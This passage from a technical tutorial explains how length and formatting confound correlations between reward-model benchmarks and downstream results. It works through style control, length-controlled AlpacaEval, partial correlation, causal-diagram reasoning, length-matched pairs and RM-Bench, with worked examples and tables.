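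Length and style features have to go into the same regression. When LMSYS left length out, the coefficient for lists was 0.111, more than three times its value with length included. Long answers presumably contain more lists, so most of the apparent preference for lists was a preference for length.

Style control changed some models' ranks considerably, though first place stayed the same. Grok-2-mini dropped from 6th to 18th and GPT-4o-mini from 6th to 11th, while Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 10th.

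The regression uses votes that people happened to cast, not an experiment that varied length. LMSYS acknowledges that something else, such as step-by-step reasoning, could make an answer both better and longer. Style control also adjusts only for features that someone has thought to count. LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* adds emojis and emotional tone, and Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report*, which describes a rival leaderboard, adds the time an answer takes to load.

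### Length-controlled AlpacaEval

AlpacaEval uses a language model as its judge. A GPT-4 model compares a policy's answers to 805 instructions with those of a fixed baseline, and the policy's score is its win rate. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, wanted to know what that win rate would be if the policy's answers were as long as the baseline's. They modelled the log odds of a win as the sum of three terms:

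- a model term, for how much better or worse the policy is than the baseline
- a length term, φ·tanh(length difference / its standard deviation)
- an instruction term, for how hard the baseline finds the instruction and how much that matters for this policy

The tanh function flattens out, so a second extra page counts for less than the first. The length-adjusted win rate is the fitted model's predicted chance of winning with the length term set to zero, averaged over all instructions.

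For instance, suppose a policy's model term is 0.2, its φ is 0.5 and its answer is one standard deviation longer than the baseline's. Ignoring the instruction term, the log odds are 0.2 + 0.5 × tanh(1) = 0.58, which is a 64% chance of winning. Without the length term, the log odds are 0.2, which is a 55% chance, so the correction lowers the policy's chance of winning by nine percentage points.

Chatbot Arena's style control estimates one length coefficient for all models, but here each policy has its own φ. A developer could exploit this by shortening a policy's answers only on instructions it handles badly. The regression would then attribute the losses to length, and the corrected score would rise. To prevent this, Dubois and colleagues added a mild penalty on large values of φ, so that the regression attributes poor results to the policy first.

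"Length-Controlled AlpacaEval" tested its length correction by prompting models to be concise or to give as much detail as possible. GPT-4 Turbo's raw win rate ranged from 22.9% with the concise prompt to 64.3% with the detailed one. After length control, the range was 41.9% to 51.6%. Some of the remaining gap may reflect a real difference in quality, since a very concise answer can leave out something useful.

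Length control also raised AlpacaEval's Spearman correlation with Chatbot Arena from 0.94 to 0.98 across 38 language models. A bootstrap test of the improvement gave p = 0.07, so the gain is likely but not certain. The Arena votes in this comparison had no style control, and human voters also tend to favour longer answers. The higher correlation therefore suggests that the GPT-4 judge rewarded length more than voters did. The corrected win rates may still have length bias, because they could match the voters' own bias more closely.

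### Partial rank correlation

The third adjustment needs a measure of length preference for each reward model. The partial rank correlation then estimates how well B and D agree once the part of each ranking that length preference Z predicts is gone:

ρ(B,D | Z) = [ρ(B,D) − ρ(B,Z)·ρ(D,Z)] / √{[1 − ρ(B,Z)²]·[1 − ρ(D,Z)²]}

An equivalent procedure makes it easier to see what the formula does:

1. Rank the reward models on B, on D and on Z.
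2. Fit a straight line that predicts the B ranks from the Z ranks, and keep the residuals, which are the differences between the actual and predicted ranks.
3. Do the same for D.
4. Compute Pearson's r between the two sets of residuals.

The five invented reward models from the first section had a rank correlation of 0.80 between benchmark accuracy and win rate. Here they are again with invented ranks for length preference:

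| Reward model | B rank | D rank | Z rank | B residual | D residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| V | 1 | 1 | 1 | −0.2 | −0.2 |
| W | 2 | 3 | 3 | −1.0 | 0.0 |
| X | 3 | 2 | 2 | 0.9 | −0.1 |
| Y | 4 | 5 | 4 | 0.1 | 1.1 |
| Z′ | 5 | 4 | 5 | 0.2 | −0.8 |

Length preference (Z) correlates at 0.90 with both the benchmark ranking (B) and the downstream ranking (D), so the predicted rank in each is 3 + 0.9 × (Z rank − 3). When these predictions are subtracted from the actual ranks, the residuals correlate at −0.05, so none of the original 0.80 correlation between B and D remains.

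In a less extreme case, B and D correlate at 0.70, B and Z at 0.60, and D and Z at 0.70. The numerator is 0.70 − 0.60 × 0.70 = 0.28, the denominator is √(0.64 × 0.51) = 0.57, and the partial correlation is 0.49. Length preference explains some of the agreement, but a fair amount remains after controlling for it.

How far the partial correlation of 0.49 can be trusted depends on the number of reward models. An approximate 95% interval comes from Fisher's transformation, ½·ln[(1 + ρ)/(1 − ρ)], which turns 0.49 into 0.536. The standard error on that scale is 1/√(n − 3 − k), where n is the number of reward models and k the number of confounders. With one confounder and 9 reward models, the interval is 0.536 ± 1.96 × 0.447, which converts back to −0.33 to 0.89. With 60 reward models, it is 0.27 to 0.66. The interval excludes zero once there are about 18 independent reward models, also with one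 confounder. The true intervals are slightly wider when the correlation is computed from ranks.

Controlling for each additional confounder widens the confidence interval around a partial correlation. With 9 reward models and the four features that Chatbot Arena uses, a partial correlation of 0.49 has an interval from −0.69 to 0.96. Adjusting the outcomes is more practical because style control estimates the effect of length from thousands of votes, whereas a partial correlation estimates it from the few rows in the validation table.

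A partial correlation can also be higher than the raw one. Tiwari (2026), in *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability*, compared the scores that two small language-model judges and nine people gave to 300 responses. The people slightly favoured longer responses. One judge did too, and controlling for length lowered its Pearson correlation with the human scores from 0.275 to 0.265. The other judge slightly favoured shorter responses, and controlling for length raised its correlation from 0.340 to 0.364, because the opposite length preferences had lowered the raw correlation. These correlations are across responses, but the same arithmetic applies to correlations across reward models.

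### Preference Proxy Evaluations

Frick and colleagues published enough detail about their nine reward models to try two of the adjustments side by side. Their benchmark, Preference Proxy Evaluations, has two parts. The first contains 16,038 pairs of answers from 20 language models, along with Chatbot Arena users' votes on them. The second uses 2,555 prompts from five tests of knowledge, mathematics, science, programming and exact instruction following, with 32 responses to each prompt from a single language model. Responses are checked for correctness by a program or against an answer key. To compute accuracy, Frick and colleagues drew five pairs per prompt, each with one correct and one incorrect response.

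The outcomes are the Arena Scores from the first section. That experiment used popular reward models with high RewardBench scores to train policies with DPO. Most of the 8,000 training prompts came from Chatbot Arena, with 500 each from a knowledge test and a mathematics test. Chatbot Arena users then compared the nine policies and three Llama models without this training over six days in September 2024, casting 12,190 votes, or about 190 for each pair of models.

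Frick and colleagues report a Pearson correlation of 0.77 between their benchmark and the outcomes. With nine reward models, the 95% interval runs from about 0.22 to 0.95. The figure is probably also somewhat too high, because they looked at 74 combinations of measure and prompt category. Scoring each reward model mainly on its weakest categories raised the correlation to 0.80. RewardBench scores correlated negatively with the outcomes for the same nine models, but the models chosen had high RewardBench scores, so those scores varied little.

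They then recomputed the Arena Scores with style control for length and Markdown formatting. The next table gives both versions of the scores, along with accuracy on the human votes for all pairs and for the pairs in which voters preferred the shorter answer.

| Reward model | Accuracy, all votes (%) | Accuracy, shorter answer won (%) | Difference | Arena Score | With style control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
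| Athene-RM-70B | 66.6 | 55.8 | 10.8 | 1216 | 1209 |
| Athene-RM-8B | 64.6 | 54.0 | 10.6 | 1209 | 1203 |
| InternLM2-7B | 62.1 | 45.8 | 16.3 | 1204 | 1201 |
| OffsetBias-8B | 59.1 | 54.0 | 5.1 | 1200 | 1197 |
| ArmoRM-8B | 60.6 | 56.8 | 3.7 | 1189 | 1185 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 62.4 | 54.7 | 7.7 | 1176 | 1171 |
| Skywork-Gemma-27B | 56.6 | 54.5 | 2.1 | 1173 | 1170 |
| InternLM2-20B | 61.0 | 52.4 | 8.6 | 1173 | 1170 |
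| Nemotron-4-340B | 59.3 | 62.7 | −3.4 | 1172 | 1170 |

Style control hardly changed the outcomes. Every policy lost between two and seven points, the gap between the best and worst narrowed from 44 points to 39, and the order stayed the same apart from ties at the bottom.

The correlations changed just as little. The Spearman correlation between mean accuracy on the correctness pairs and the Arena Score is 0.44 before style control and 0.45 after. (The short formula with d², which assumes no ties, gives 0.45 and 0.47.) Frick and colleagues likewise report no change for the correctness measures and a slight decrease for the measures based on human votes. They suggest that correctness may be the more robust measure of a reward model's quality, regardless of the style of the answers.

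They also ran a length-only scorer through the benchmark, a good check that few other developers run. The scorer gets 46% on the correctness pairs and only 31% on the programming ones, so a length preference slightly lowers a reward model's score there. On the human votes, the scorer gets 59.8%, better than three of the nine real reward models.

The human-vote half of the benchmark may therefore agree with the outcome partly because both reward longer answers. Chatbot Arena users cast both sets of votes. Another measure in the benchmark checks whether a reward model's scores put the 20 language models in the same order as the voters did. It separates the length-only scorer from real reward models much better: the length-only scorer has a rank correlation of 0.34, while the nine real reward models have 0.69 to 0.95. Yet this measure had almost no correlation with the outcomes. Frick and colleagues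 think that accuracy predicts better because it checks individual pairs, as training does, but it may also predict better because it gives more credit for length.

A partial correlation can test this suspicion, using the "Difference" column to measure length preference. In the simple model from the first section, a length preference z adds z points of accuracy when the longer answer is better and subtracts z when the shorter one is. If the longer answer won in a share p of the votes, a reward model's accuracy on all votes minus its accuracy when the shorter answer won is 2pz. All the reward models were scored on the same votes, so p is the same for all of them, and the column ranks them by z.

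Length preference measured this way has a Spearman correlation of 0.77 with the Arena Scores, higher than either benchmark measure. Nemotron-4-340B, the only one of the nine that preferred shorter answers, produced the lowest-rated policy. InternLM2-7B had by far the strongest preference for long answers, and its policy came third even though its correctness accuracy was the second lowest. The next table shows how each adjustment changes the correlation between benchmark and outcome.

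| Benchmark measure | Coefficient | No adjustment | Outcomes with style control | Length preference partialled out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness accuracy | Spearman | 0.44 | 0.45 | 0.32 |
| Correctness accuracy | Pearson | 0.60 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| Accuracy on human votes | Spearman | 0.67 | 0.68 | 0.17 |
| Accuracy on human votes | Pearson | 0.71 | 0.66 | 0.49 |

Style control alone would suggest that length has nothing to do with the benchmark's success. The partial correlations fit this fairly well for correctness accuracy, but for accuracy on human votes they remove between a third and three quarters of the agreement with downstream results. Both results can be right, because style control removes the votes that a policy gains by writing longer answers, while partial correlation removes everything associated with a reward model's length preference, including anything that makes its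 policies better in other ways.

The partial correlations may well remove too much. A reward model that imitates voters closely will pick up their preference for long answers along with their better judgements, so part of the "Difference" column probably reflects how well the model learned from people. Skywork-Gemma-27B has a small difference partly because its overall agreement with voters is low, at 56.6%. Whether to remove the effects of a variable like length depends on whether it is a competing explanation to quality or a step towards quality.

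The choice of measure matters just as much. The middle column, accuracy when the shorter answer won, mixes length preference with general accuracy. An analyst might reasonably have used it instead, treating low accuracy as a sign that a reward model favours length. Partialling it out leaves Spearman correlations of 0.46 for correctness and 0.67 for human votes, almost exactly the unadjusted values, so the analyst would have concluded that length played no role.

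Nine reward models are too few to settle the matter, and the interval around the partial correlation of 0.17 runs from −0.61 to 0.78. Still, the correctness half of the benchmark has a better case than the human-vote half, even though the human-vote half has the higher raw correlation. The correctness half's correlation depends less on the adjustment, and the length-only scorer rules out the most direct way length could have produced it. Pairs matched for length would test the human-vote half more directly, without first estimating a length preference.

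### When style control changes which run looks best

*Nemotron-Cascade* reports a much larger effect of style control. It used a 7-billion-parameter reward model to train a policy of the same size in three ways, then scored the resulting policies on ArenaHard with and without style control. It also tested them on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition with checked answers.

| Training recipe | Steps | ArenaHard | ArenaHard with style control | AIME 2025 |
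|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss averaged over all tokens | 350 | 46.63 | 43.05 | 52.55 |
| Loss averaged within each response first | 550 | 48.71 | 46.60 | 53.23 |
| The same, with extreme rewards scaled down | 950 | 50.78 | 45.76 | 51.20 |

A developer going by the raw score would choose the third recipe, which scored two points higher than the second. With style control it scored almost a point lower, and its mathematics score also fell. Its scores on two programming tests rose by about half a point, so the results on checked tasks were mixed. The differences are small, and each row is the best checkpoint from a single run. But all three rows used the same reward model, so a reward benchmark could not have predicted any of these differences, and such noise weakens every correlation between benchmark and outcome.

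The gap between the two ArenaHard scores was 2.1 to 5.0 points in these runs, but only 0.9 and 1.7 points in two runs with a 72-billion-parameter reward model. The smaller gap may not be due only to the reward model's size, because those two runs started from a different policy, and training brought its score to about 90, which leaves less room for style to make a difference. However, *Nemotron-Cascade* also describes runs that varied only the size of the reward model, and those with smaller reward models lost more points under style control.

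In that set of runs, answer length made RewardBench look less predictive than it was. The smallest reward model had the lowest RewardBench score, 91.98 against 95.15 for the largest, but its policy narrowed the gap in downstream results by writing longer answers. With style control on, that gap widened, bringing the two policies' results closer to what the RewardBench scores predicted.

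## When adjustment removes the wrong thing or too little

In Frick and colleagues' data, controlling for length preference cut the rank correlation between accuracy on human votes and the Arena Scores from 0.67 to 0.17. The fairer figure is 0.17 if the better reward models did well on both measures because both reward length, but 0.67 if those models prefer longer answers because such answers tell the reader more. The nine rows of data are consistent with both explanations, so an analyst has to rely on a causal assumption to choose between them.

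### Length as confounder, mediator or collider

*A Crash Course in Good and Bad Controls* (Cinelli, Forney and Pearl, 2020) uses causal diagrams to show which variables an analyst should adjust for. Response length can be a confounder, a mediator or a collider. Adjusting for a confounder removes a spurious part of a correlation. A mediator lies on the path from a cause to its effect, so adjusting for it removes part of the effect itself. A collider is a common effect of two variables, and adjusting for it can make them correlate when they are otherwise unrelated.

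Length preference is a confounder if the raters who labelled the benchmark's pairs and the voters who compared the policies were tired and chose the longer answer whenever they were unsure. In that case, adjusting for it is correct.

Suppose the prompts are about the side effects of drugs, and reward models differ in how well they detect omitted side effects. A policy trained with a better detector lists more side effects, which makes its answers longer and leads pharmacists to grade them higher. If every extra sentence names one more side effect, comparing policies at equal length means comparing policies that name equally many. The correlation between benchmark and grades then falls to zero, even though the benchmark was measuring what it should.

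Length usually tracks coverage less closely than that. Suppose B, D and the length of the policies' answers each have a correlation of 0.8 with target quality and are otherwise unrelated. The raw correlation between B and D is then 0.64, all of it due to quality, and adjusting for length reduces it to 0.39. Cinelli and colleagues also count such a by-product of a mediator as a bad control, because adjusting for it partly adjusts for the mediator.

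Adjusting for a collider, a variable affected by two others, can create a correlation between unrelated quantities. Suppose the benchmark gives higher scores to reward models that prefer long answers, but length doesn't affect the judge's ratings. Some developers also trained their policies for more steps than others, which made those policies both better and wordier. Answer length then depends on both the reward model's length preference and the number of training steps, while B and D are unrelated. Among policies whose answers average 300 words, those trained with a reward model that has a stronger length preference must have had fewer training steps, so they tend to be worse. If the two causes contribute equally to length, B correlates 0.8 with length preference, and D correlates 0.8 with training steps, adjusting for answer length produces a correlation of −0.47 between B and D. If the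 benchmark favoured short answers instead, the adjustment would produce +0.47, and a useless benchmark would look valid. The analyst could avoid this by controlling for the reward model's length preference, which the number of training steps does not affect, instead of answer length.

Adjustment can also strengthen an existing bias, so a correlation that rises after adjustment is not always more accurate. Suppose B correlates 0.6 with length preference and 0.6 with the capability of the base model, while D comes from checked tasks and correlates 0.6 with capability and not at all with length. The raw correlation of 0.36 between B and D comes entirely from capability. Controlling for length raises it to 0.45, because this removes the variation in B that came from length preference, and capability accounts for more of what remains.

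There is some evidence that length is more than a confounder. Fein and colleagues cite earlier work that explains length bias partly by how much information an answer contains, and they note that existing corrections often go too far and hurt downstream performance. Their own standard requires only that length make no difference to the reward when correctness is the same.

### Longer answers score higher, longer writers do not

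*Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (Lin, 2026) gives a case where the apparent effect of length depends on what the analyst compares. GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5, each at three levels of reasoning effort, answered 24 open-ended questions from Taiwanese national examinations. The same six configurations then graded every answer three times against a rubric. For 16 of the questions, the rubric included an official answer.

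Longer answers to the same question tended to score higher, with a median rank correlation between length and score of 0.60 to 0.74, depending on the grader. Although this looks like a strong preference for length, Sonnet's answers ran to about 520 characters and Luna's to about 230, and their average scores were almost the same, at 0.875 and 0.868 of full marks. With more reasoning effort, Luna's scores rose from 0.790 to 0.934 while its answers stayed about the same length. At high effort, its 234-character answers scored 0.055 higher than Sonnet's 538-character answers.

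Lin identifies this as an aggregation reversal, also known as Simpson's paradox, in which an association at one level of analysis disappears or changes sign at another. An invented question worth one point for each of three facts reproduces the pattern. Two writers each answer it three times:

| Facts covered (score) | Terse writer, words | Wordy writer, words |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 50 |
| 2 | 40 | 100 |
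| 3 | 60 | 150 |

Across the six answers, length and score have a rank correlation of 0.72. The wordy writer's answers are 2.5 times as long on average as the other writer's, yet both writers average two points. Each writer's longer answers contain more facts, but the difference in length between the two writers is only a matter of style.

A straight line fitted to all six answers has a slope of 0.0125 points per word. Using that slope to correct for the 60-word gap between the writers would put the wordier one 0.75 points behind, although both covered the same facts.

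Validation studies compare policies, so they depend on differences between models. Chatbot Arena's style control estimates its length coefficient mostly from how results between the same two models vary with the length of their answers, then applies it to differences between models. If that coefficient partly reflects completeness, the correction will take too much from a policy that is merely long-winded. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) reports an association open to the same doubt. When language models judged answers to medical questions, an answer twice as long ranked 1.31 places higher, after controlling for which model wrote it and where it appeared. Controlling for the model leaves only the variation among answers from the same model, where length and completeness are hardest to separate.

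Lin concludes that graders with a rubric don't reward length. The evidence is decent but not conclusive, because each length range comes from a single model family. The averages would also come out equal if Sonnet's answers were slightly worse and the graders raised their scores slightly for length. No human marked the answers, and graders with an official answer to check against have less room to reward length than voters do.

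### When the better answer is nearly always longer

To separate length from quality, an analyst needs comparisons in which the better response is the shorter one. *JUDGMENTBENCH* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) had almost none. It prompted Claude Opus 4.6 to complete 30 legal tasks at three levels of quality, asking for intermediate, good or excellent work on six dimensions such as precision and completeness. Practising lawyers made 1,530 comparisons between versions of different quality and preferred the higher-quality one 66.9% of the time, but that version was also the longer one in 99.3% of the comparisons.

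The better version was the shorter one in only about 11 comparisons. A regression with one variable for which version was better and another for which was longer would have standard errors about six times as large as if the two variables were unrelated.

Yang and colleagues also found no significant trend in lawyers' choices as the length gap grew. Lawyers chose the higher-quality version in 64.0% of the comparisons with the smallest gaps and 65.7% of those with the largest. An analyst who adjusted for the number of extra words might have concluded that length didn't matter.

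Yang and colleagues then reversed the lengths. They kept each excellent version and had the model write a new lower-quality version, with a target length that was longer than the excellent one by as many words as the old version had been shorter. If the excellent version had 2,000 words and the old lower-quality one had 1,400, the target was 2,600. Twelve of the original lawyers made 300 of these comparisons. The excellent version's win rate fell from 70.3% to 43.7%, a drop of 26.7 points with a 95% interval from 11.3 to 41.1.

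A simple model splits the original advantage into ℓ points associated with length and r points from everything else:

before: 50 + r + ℓ = 70.3  
after: 50 + r − ℓ = 43.7

This gives ℓ = 13.3 and r = 7.0, so about 66% of the excellent version's original advantage was associated with length. The interval for that share is roughly 44% to 94%, and it would probably be wider if it accounted for similarities between comparisons on the same task.

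The model assumes that being longer helps the excellent version exactly as much as being shorter hurts it. Yang and colleagues also decline to call the 66% a bias. A language model that has to write 2,600 words instead of 1,400 may add useful analysis, or padding that makes the work worse, so the new version can differ in more than length. The experiment is good evidence that length, or something that came with it, mattered a great deal to these lawyers, but it doesn't show whether they rewarded the length itself or the extra analysis.

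A reward benchmark whose better answers are nearly always longer would have the same problem. Developers can check for this by scoring the benchmark's answers by word count alone. Both halves of Preference Proxy Evaluations pass, since the length-only scorer got many pairs wrong on each.

### A noisy control leaves a spurious correlation

Even when length or style is a confounder, adjusting for a poor measure of it removes only part of its influence. *Statistically Controlling for Confounding Constructs Is Harder than You Think* (Westfall and Yarkoni, 2016) illustrates this with ice cream sales and swimming-pool deaths, which both rise in hot weather. Their correlation is 0.49. It falls only to 0.33 after controlling for a rating of how hot each day felt, but to −0.02 after controlling for the actual temperature.

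The same thing can happen with reward models. Suppose B and D each correlate at 0.8 with a reward model's true style preference and are otherwise uncorrelated.

1. The raw correlation between B and D is 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64.
2. The analyst's measure of style preference has a reliability of 0.6, which means that 60% of its variance is real and the rest is noise. It therefore correlates √0.6 = 0.77 with the true preference.
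3. Its correlation with B, and with D, is 0.8 × 0.77 = 0.62.
4. The partial correlation is (0.64 − 0.62²)/(1 − 0.62²) = 0.42.

The correct answer is zero. A reliability of 0.8 still leaves 0.26, and one of 0.9 leaves 0.15.

A larger study makes this mistake more convincing. With 9 independent reward models, a test at the 5% level would find the spurious 0.42 significant about 17% of the time. This rises to 36% with 17 models and 99% with 100. Adding reward models reduces the random error but not the noise in the control.

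A response's length can be counted exactly, but the control in a validation study is usually a reward model's preference for length, which the analyst has to estimate from a set of responses. That preference can even change direction between sets, as it does for Skywork-Llama-8B, so an estimate from one set may be a poor guide to training on other prompts. To get a rough idea of how reliable the estimates are, the analyst could estimate each reward model's preference on two unrelated sets of prompts and correlate the results across models.

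Noise in the measure of quality has the opposite effect. *Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) simulates preferences that depend only on an answer's content, with a hidden variable that affects both content and length. A reward model with only a noisy measure of content also learns to give length some weight, because length carries information about content that the measure misses. Inferring from this weight that people favour long answers would be wrong.

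Westfall and Yarkoni recommend statistical models that explicitly include measurement error, but these require a much larger sample. In their simulations of a predictor that overlaps heavily with the control, detecting a true partial correlation of 0.3 with 80% probability took about 80 cases with a perfectly reliable control, 180 with a reliability of 0.8 and 1,200 with a reliability of 0.4. For comparison, Malik and colleagues' collection of 113 reward models, many of them related, is unusually large for this field.

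The same work criticises a common argument for new measures, which could easily appear in a paper on a new reward benchmark. A researcher enters the old and new measures into one regression, finds that only the new one is significant, and concludes that it is better. But when the two measures are equally good, exactly one of them can still come out significant more than half the time. The researcher should test the difference between the two coefficients instead.

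### Uncounted features and curved effects

An adjustment can only remove the features the analyst measured, as they measured them. *MedArena* (2026), which compares language models using clinicians' preferences, adjusts for length, headers, lists, bold text and whether an answer contains citations. It does not adjust for confident wording or a reassuring tone, and its citation variable has the same value whether a reference is real or invented.

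The features that matter also vary from judge to judge. Yang and colleagues predicted judges' preferences from word count, readability, headings and similar surface features. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the predictions scored 0.67 for the lawyers, 0.75 for GPT-5.4-mini and 0.57 for GPT-5.4. These scores don't measure bias, because the features also correlated with quality in their data. But the differences suggest that a correction fitted to one judge may not suit another.

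Most adjustments also assume that every extra unit of length has the same effect. But voters might like 400-word answers and dislike both 50-word and 2,000-word ones. Suppose five reward models have length preferences of −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2, and the benchmark and the outcome both penalise the square of that preference. B and D then correlate perfectly, entirely because of length preference. But length preference has zero correlation with either B or D, because opposite preferences are penalised equally, so partialling it out removes nothing. Using ranks doesn't help, because it also assumes that the effect runs in one direction.

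The tanh term in length-controlled AlpacaEval would miss this pattern too, because it never turns downwards. *Towards Faithful and Controllable Personalization via Critique-Post-Edit Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses binned smoothing, which averages results within ranges of length, because it found a formula hard to choose in advance. That works with thousands of responses, but with nine or 17 reward models an analyst can only plot B and D against length preference and look for a bend.

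### What an analyst should report

Readers need the raw correlation and the adjusted one side by side. *A Survey of LLM Prompt Datasets* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) gives both when relating features of 10,000 prompts to GPT-4's scores for the responses. Prompts with more varied vocabulary seemed to get better responses, with a rank correlation of 0.257, but controlling for prompt length reduced this to 0.024. Most of the association for formatting characters remained, going from −0.308 to −0.197. Length is a convincing confounder for vocabulary because the paper measures variety as the share of distinct words, which tends to fall as text gets longer.

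An analyst should also publish the causal diagram behind the adjustment and specify whether "length" means the reward model's preference for length or the length of the policy's answers. If a colleague could reasonably argue that quality affects length, the raw and adjusted correlations are results under two competing diagrams, and the adjusted one is not simply a correction of the raw one.

A sensitivity analysis then shows how wrong the assumptions would have to be to change the conclusion. In the example from the previous section, B and D correlated at 0.70, B and length preference at 0.60, and D and length preference at 0.70, which left a partial correlation of 0.49. That calculation treats the length measure as perfect. If its reliability is α and its errors are unrelated to B and D, the corrected value is

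[0.70 − 0.60 × 0.70/α] / √[(1 − 0.60²/α)(1 − 0.70²/α)]

Westfall and Yarkoni advise trying a range of reliabilities when there is no way to estimate the right one:

| Assumed reliability of the length measure | Correlation left between B and D |
|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.49 |
| 0.9 | 0.45 |
| 0.8 | 0.38 |
| 0.7 | 0.26 |
| 0.6 | 0.00 |

The same arithmetic applies to unmeasured confounders. To explain the remaining 0.49, another confounder would have to correlate about 0.70 with both B and D after controlling for length, which is slightly stronger than length's own correlations. With 60 reward models, however, the lower end of the interval around 0.49 is 0.27, and a confounder that correlates 0.52 with each would explain that. The base model's general capability could plausibly correlate that strongly with both, so the analyst should measure it and include it in the table.

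## Testing agreement on response pairs matched for length and style

An analyst can score the reward models only on pairs whose better and worse responses are alike in length and formatting, then check whether these scores still rank the reward models as the downstream outcomes do. Adjusting for length instead requires estimating how much length matters, and nine or 17 reward models are too few to estimate that well.

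### How matching removes length

Suppose a reward model's score is u + g(L), where u depends on a response's content and g(L) on its length. The gap between two responses' scores is

(u₁ − u₂) + [g(L₁) − g(L₂)]

If two responses are equally long, the effect of length on reward cancels when their rewards are compared, whatever shape that effect takes. A regression has to assume a shape, such as a straight line or the tanh curve in length-controlled AlpacaEval. Matching also works when the reward rises with length up to a point and then falls.

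Matching works only if the benchmark contains better and worse responses of similar length. In *JUDGMENTBENCH*, the better legal work was nearly always the longer version, so exact matching would leave almost no pairs to analyse. A regression would still produce an estimate, but only by extrapolating into a range with no data. With matching, the lack of pairs at least makes it clear that the benchmark can't be used to test agreement separately from length.

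One way to get matched pairs is to select those that occur naturally, within some tolerance. Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning in Practice*, studied 74,508 pairs from a dataset for training reward models and found 17,029, or 23%, whose two responses were within 30 words of each other. Their method gives each training pair a weight, and these weights had a slight correlation of −0.075 with how much the chosen response used numbered lists compared with the rejected one. Among the length-matched pairs it was −0.006, so nearly all of the apparent link with lists came from length. (A tolerance of 30 words is loose for 40-word answers and strict for 800-word ones, so a percentage is often better.)

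Naturally matched pairs may not be typical of the benchmark. They might include more arithmetic questions and fewer open-ended requests, and this difference in prompts could change the ranking. The analyst can check this by comparing the ranking on matched pairs with the ranking on unmatched pairs that have the same mix of prompts.

The other way to match pairs is to rewrite both responses in a common style. This keeps every prompt and creates matched pairs where none existed, but the rewriter may change more than the style.

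Neither approach controls for features that nobody matched. *Fast-Slow Thinking RM* (2026) describes such a feature in the mathematics pairs of the original RewardBench, where the preferred solution often puts its final result in a box and the rejected one puts it after an "Answer" heading. Matching on length would not remove this difference. Matching on length is also a mistake when length is a mediator, since it discards pairs in which the longer answer is better because it covers more.

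### How matching can reverse a ranking

Suppose reward model A has an accuracy of 72% on a benchmark and reward model B has 70%, but on the matched pairs A has 58% and B has 66%. The table shows how both results can be true.

| Pairs | Share of benchmark | Accuracy of A (%) | Accuracy of B (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better response is longer | 60% | 86 | 74 |
| Responses are alike in length | 30% | 58 | 66 |
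| Better response is shorter | 10% | 30 | 58 |
| All pairs | 100% | 72 | 70 |

A's score changes by 28 points depending on which response is longer, and B's by only eight. A leads overall because the benchmark has six times as many pairs where favouring the longer response raises the score as pairs where it lowers it.

If two reward models swap ranks on matched pairs, length affects the benchmark's ranking, but the swap doesn't show which ranking better predicts downstream results. A general fall in accuracy doesn't show this either, since matched pairs may be harder for every reward model. The analyst has to correlate accuracy on matched pairs with downstream results and compare that correlation with the one for the whole benchmark. If the two are similar, the benchmark's agreement with downstream results doesn't depend on its longer answers being better. If the correlation is much weaker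 on matched pairs, part of the agreement probably came from length.

The algebra from the first section shows what matching leaves behind. It sets b, the effect of length preference on the benchmark score, to zero. The covariance between benchmark and outcome is then

Cov(B, D) = ac·Var(Q) + ad·Cov(Q, Z)

Matching removes the term bd·Var(Z), through which length alone could produce agreement. The last term remains if the outcome rewards length (d is not zero) and reward models that judge quality well also differ in their length preference. Checked tasks, for which d should be close to zero, are therefore the best outcomes to use with matched pairs.

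### RM-Bench

In one example from *RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024), a reward model gave a score of 4.48 to a correct sentence about Schrödinger's cat. It gave 4.47 to the same sentence with "superposition" changed to "entanglement", which makes it wrong, and 4.66 to a longer version of the wrong sentence.

Liu and colleagues' benchmark has 1,327 prompts in chat, code, mathematics and safety. For chat, they prompted a model to introduce factual errors into responses, and human annotators checked the responses. For code and mathematics, they sampled several GPT-4o responses to each prompt and used tests or known answers to pick a correct and an incorrect one.

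Each response comes in three styles: concise, detailed plain text, and detailed text with Markdown formatting such as headings and bold type. GPT-4o removed the formatting from the original responses to make the plain versions, then summarised those to make the concise ones. Comparing every style of the better response with every style of the worse one gives nine accuracy scores.

| Style of better response | Worse response concise | Worse response detailed | Worse response detailed with Markdown |
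|---|---|---|---|
| Concise | Normal | Hard | Hard |
| Detailed | Easy | Normal | Hard |
| Detailed with Markdown | Easy | Easy | Normal |

Easy, normal and hard accuracy are the averages of the cells with those labels. Normal accuracy covers the pairs matched for length and style. In the hard cells, the worse response has the more elaborate style, so a preference for length and formatting lowers the score and a preference for brevity raises it.

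The matching is close in mathematics, where the detailed responses average 500 tokens when correct and 504 when incorrect. It is looser in chat, where correct ones average 351 tokens and incorrect ones 406, so even normal accuracy there slightly penalises a reward model that prefers longer responses.

The next table gives results for four reward models that Liu and colleagues tested in 2024 and three newer ones. The newer scores come from *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), and Wang, Donoway and Murfet reproduce them.

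| Reward model (year of test) | Easy (%) | Normal (%) | Hard (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B (2024) | 89.0 | 74.7 | 46.6 |
| Nemotron-340B-Reward (2024) | 81.0 | 71.4 | 56.1 |
| BTRM-Qwen2-7B (2024) | 90.7 | 69.7 | 34.5 |
| SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct (2024) | 57.5 | 67.6 | 69.4 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-0.6B (2025) | 90.3 | 78.0 | 54.8 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B (2025) | 91.9 | 85.7 | 70.1 |
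| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B-40M (2025) | 97.6 | 96.9 | 93.5 |

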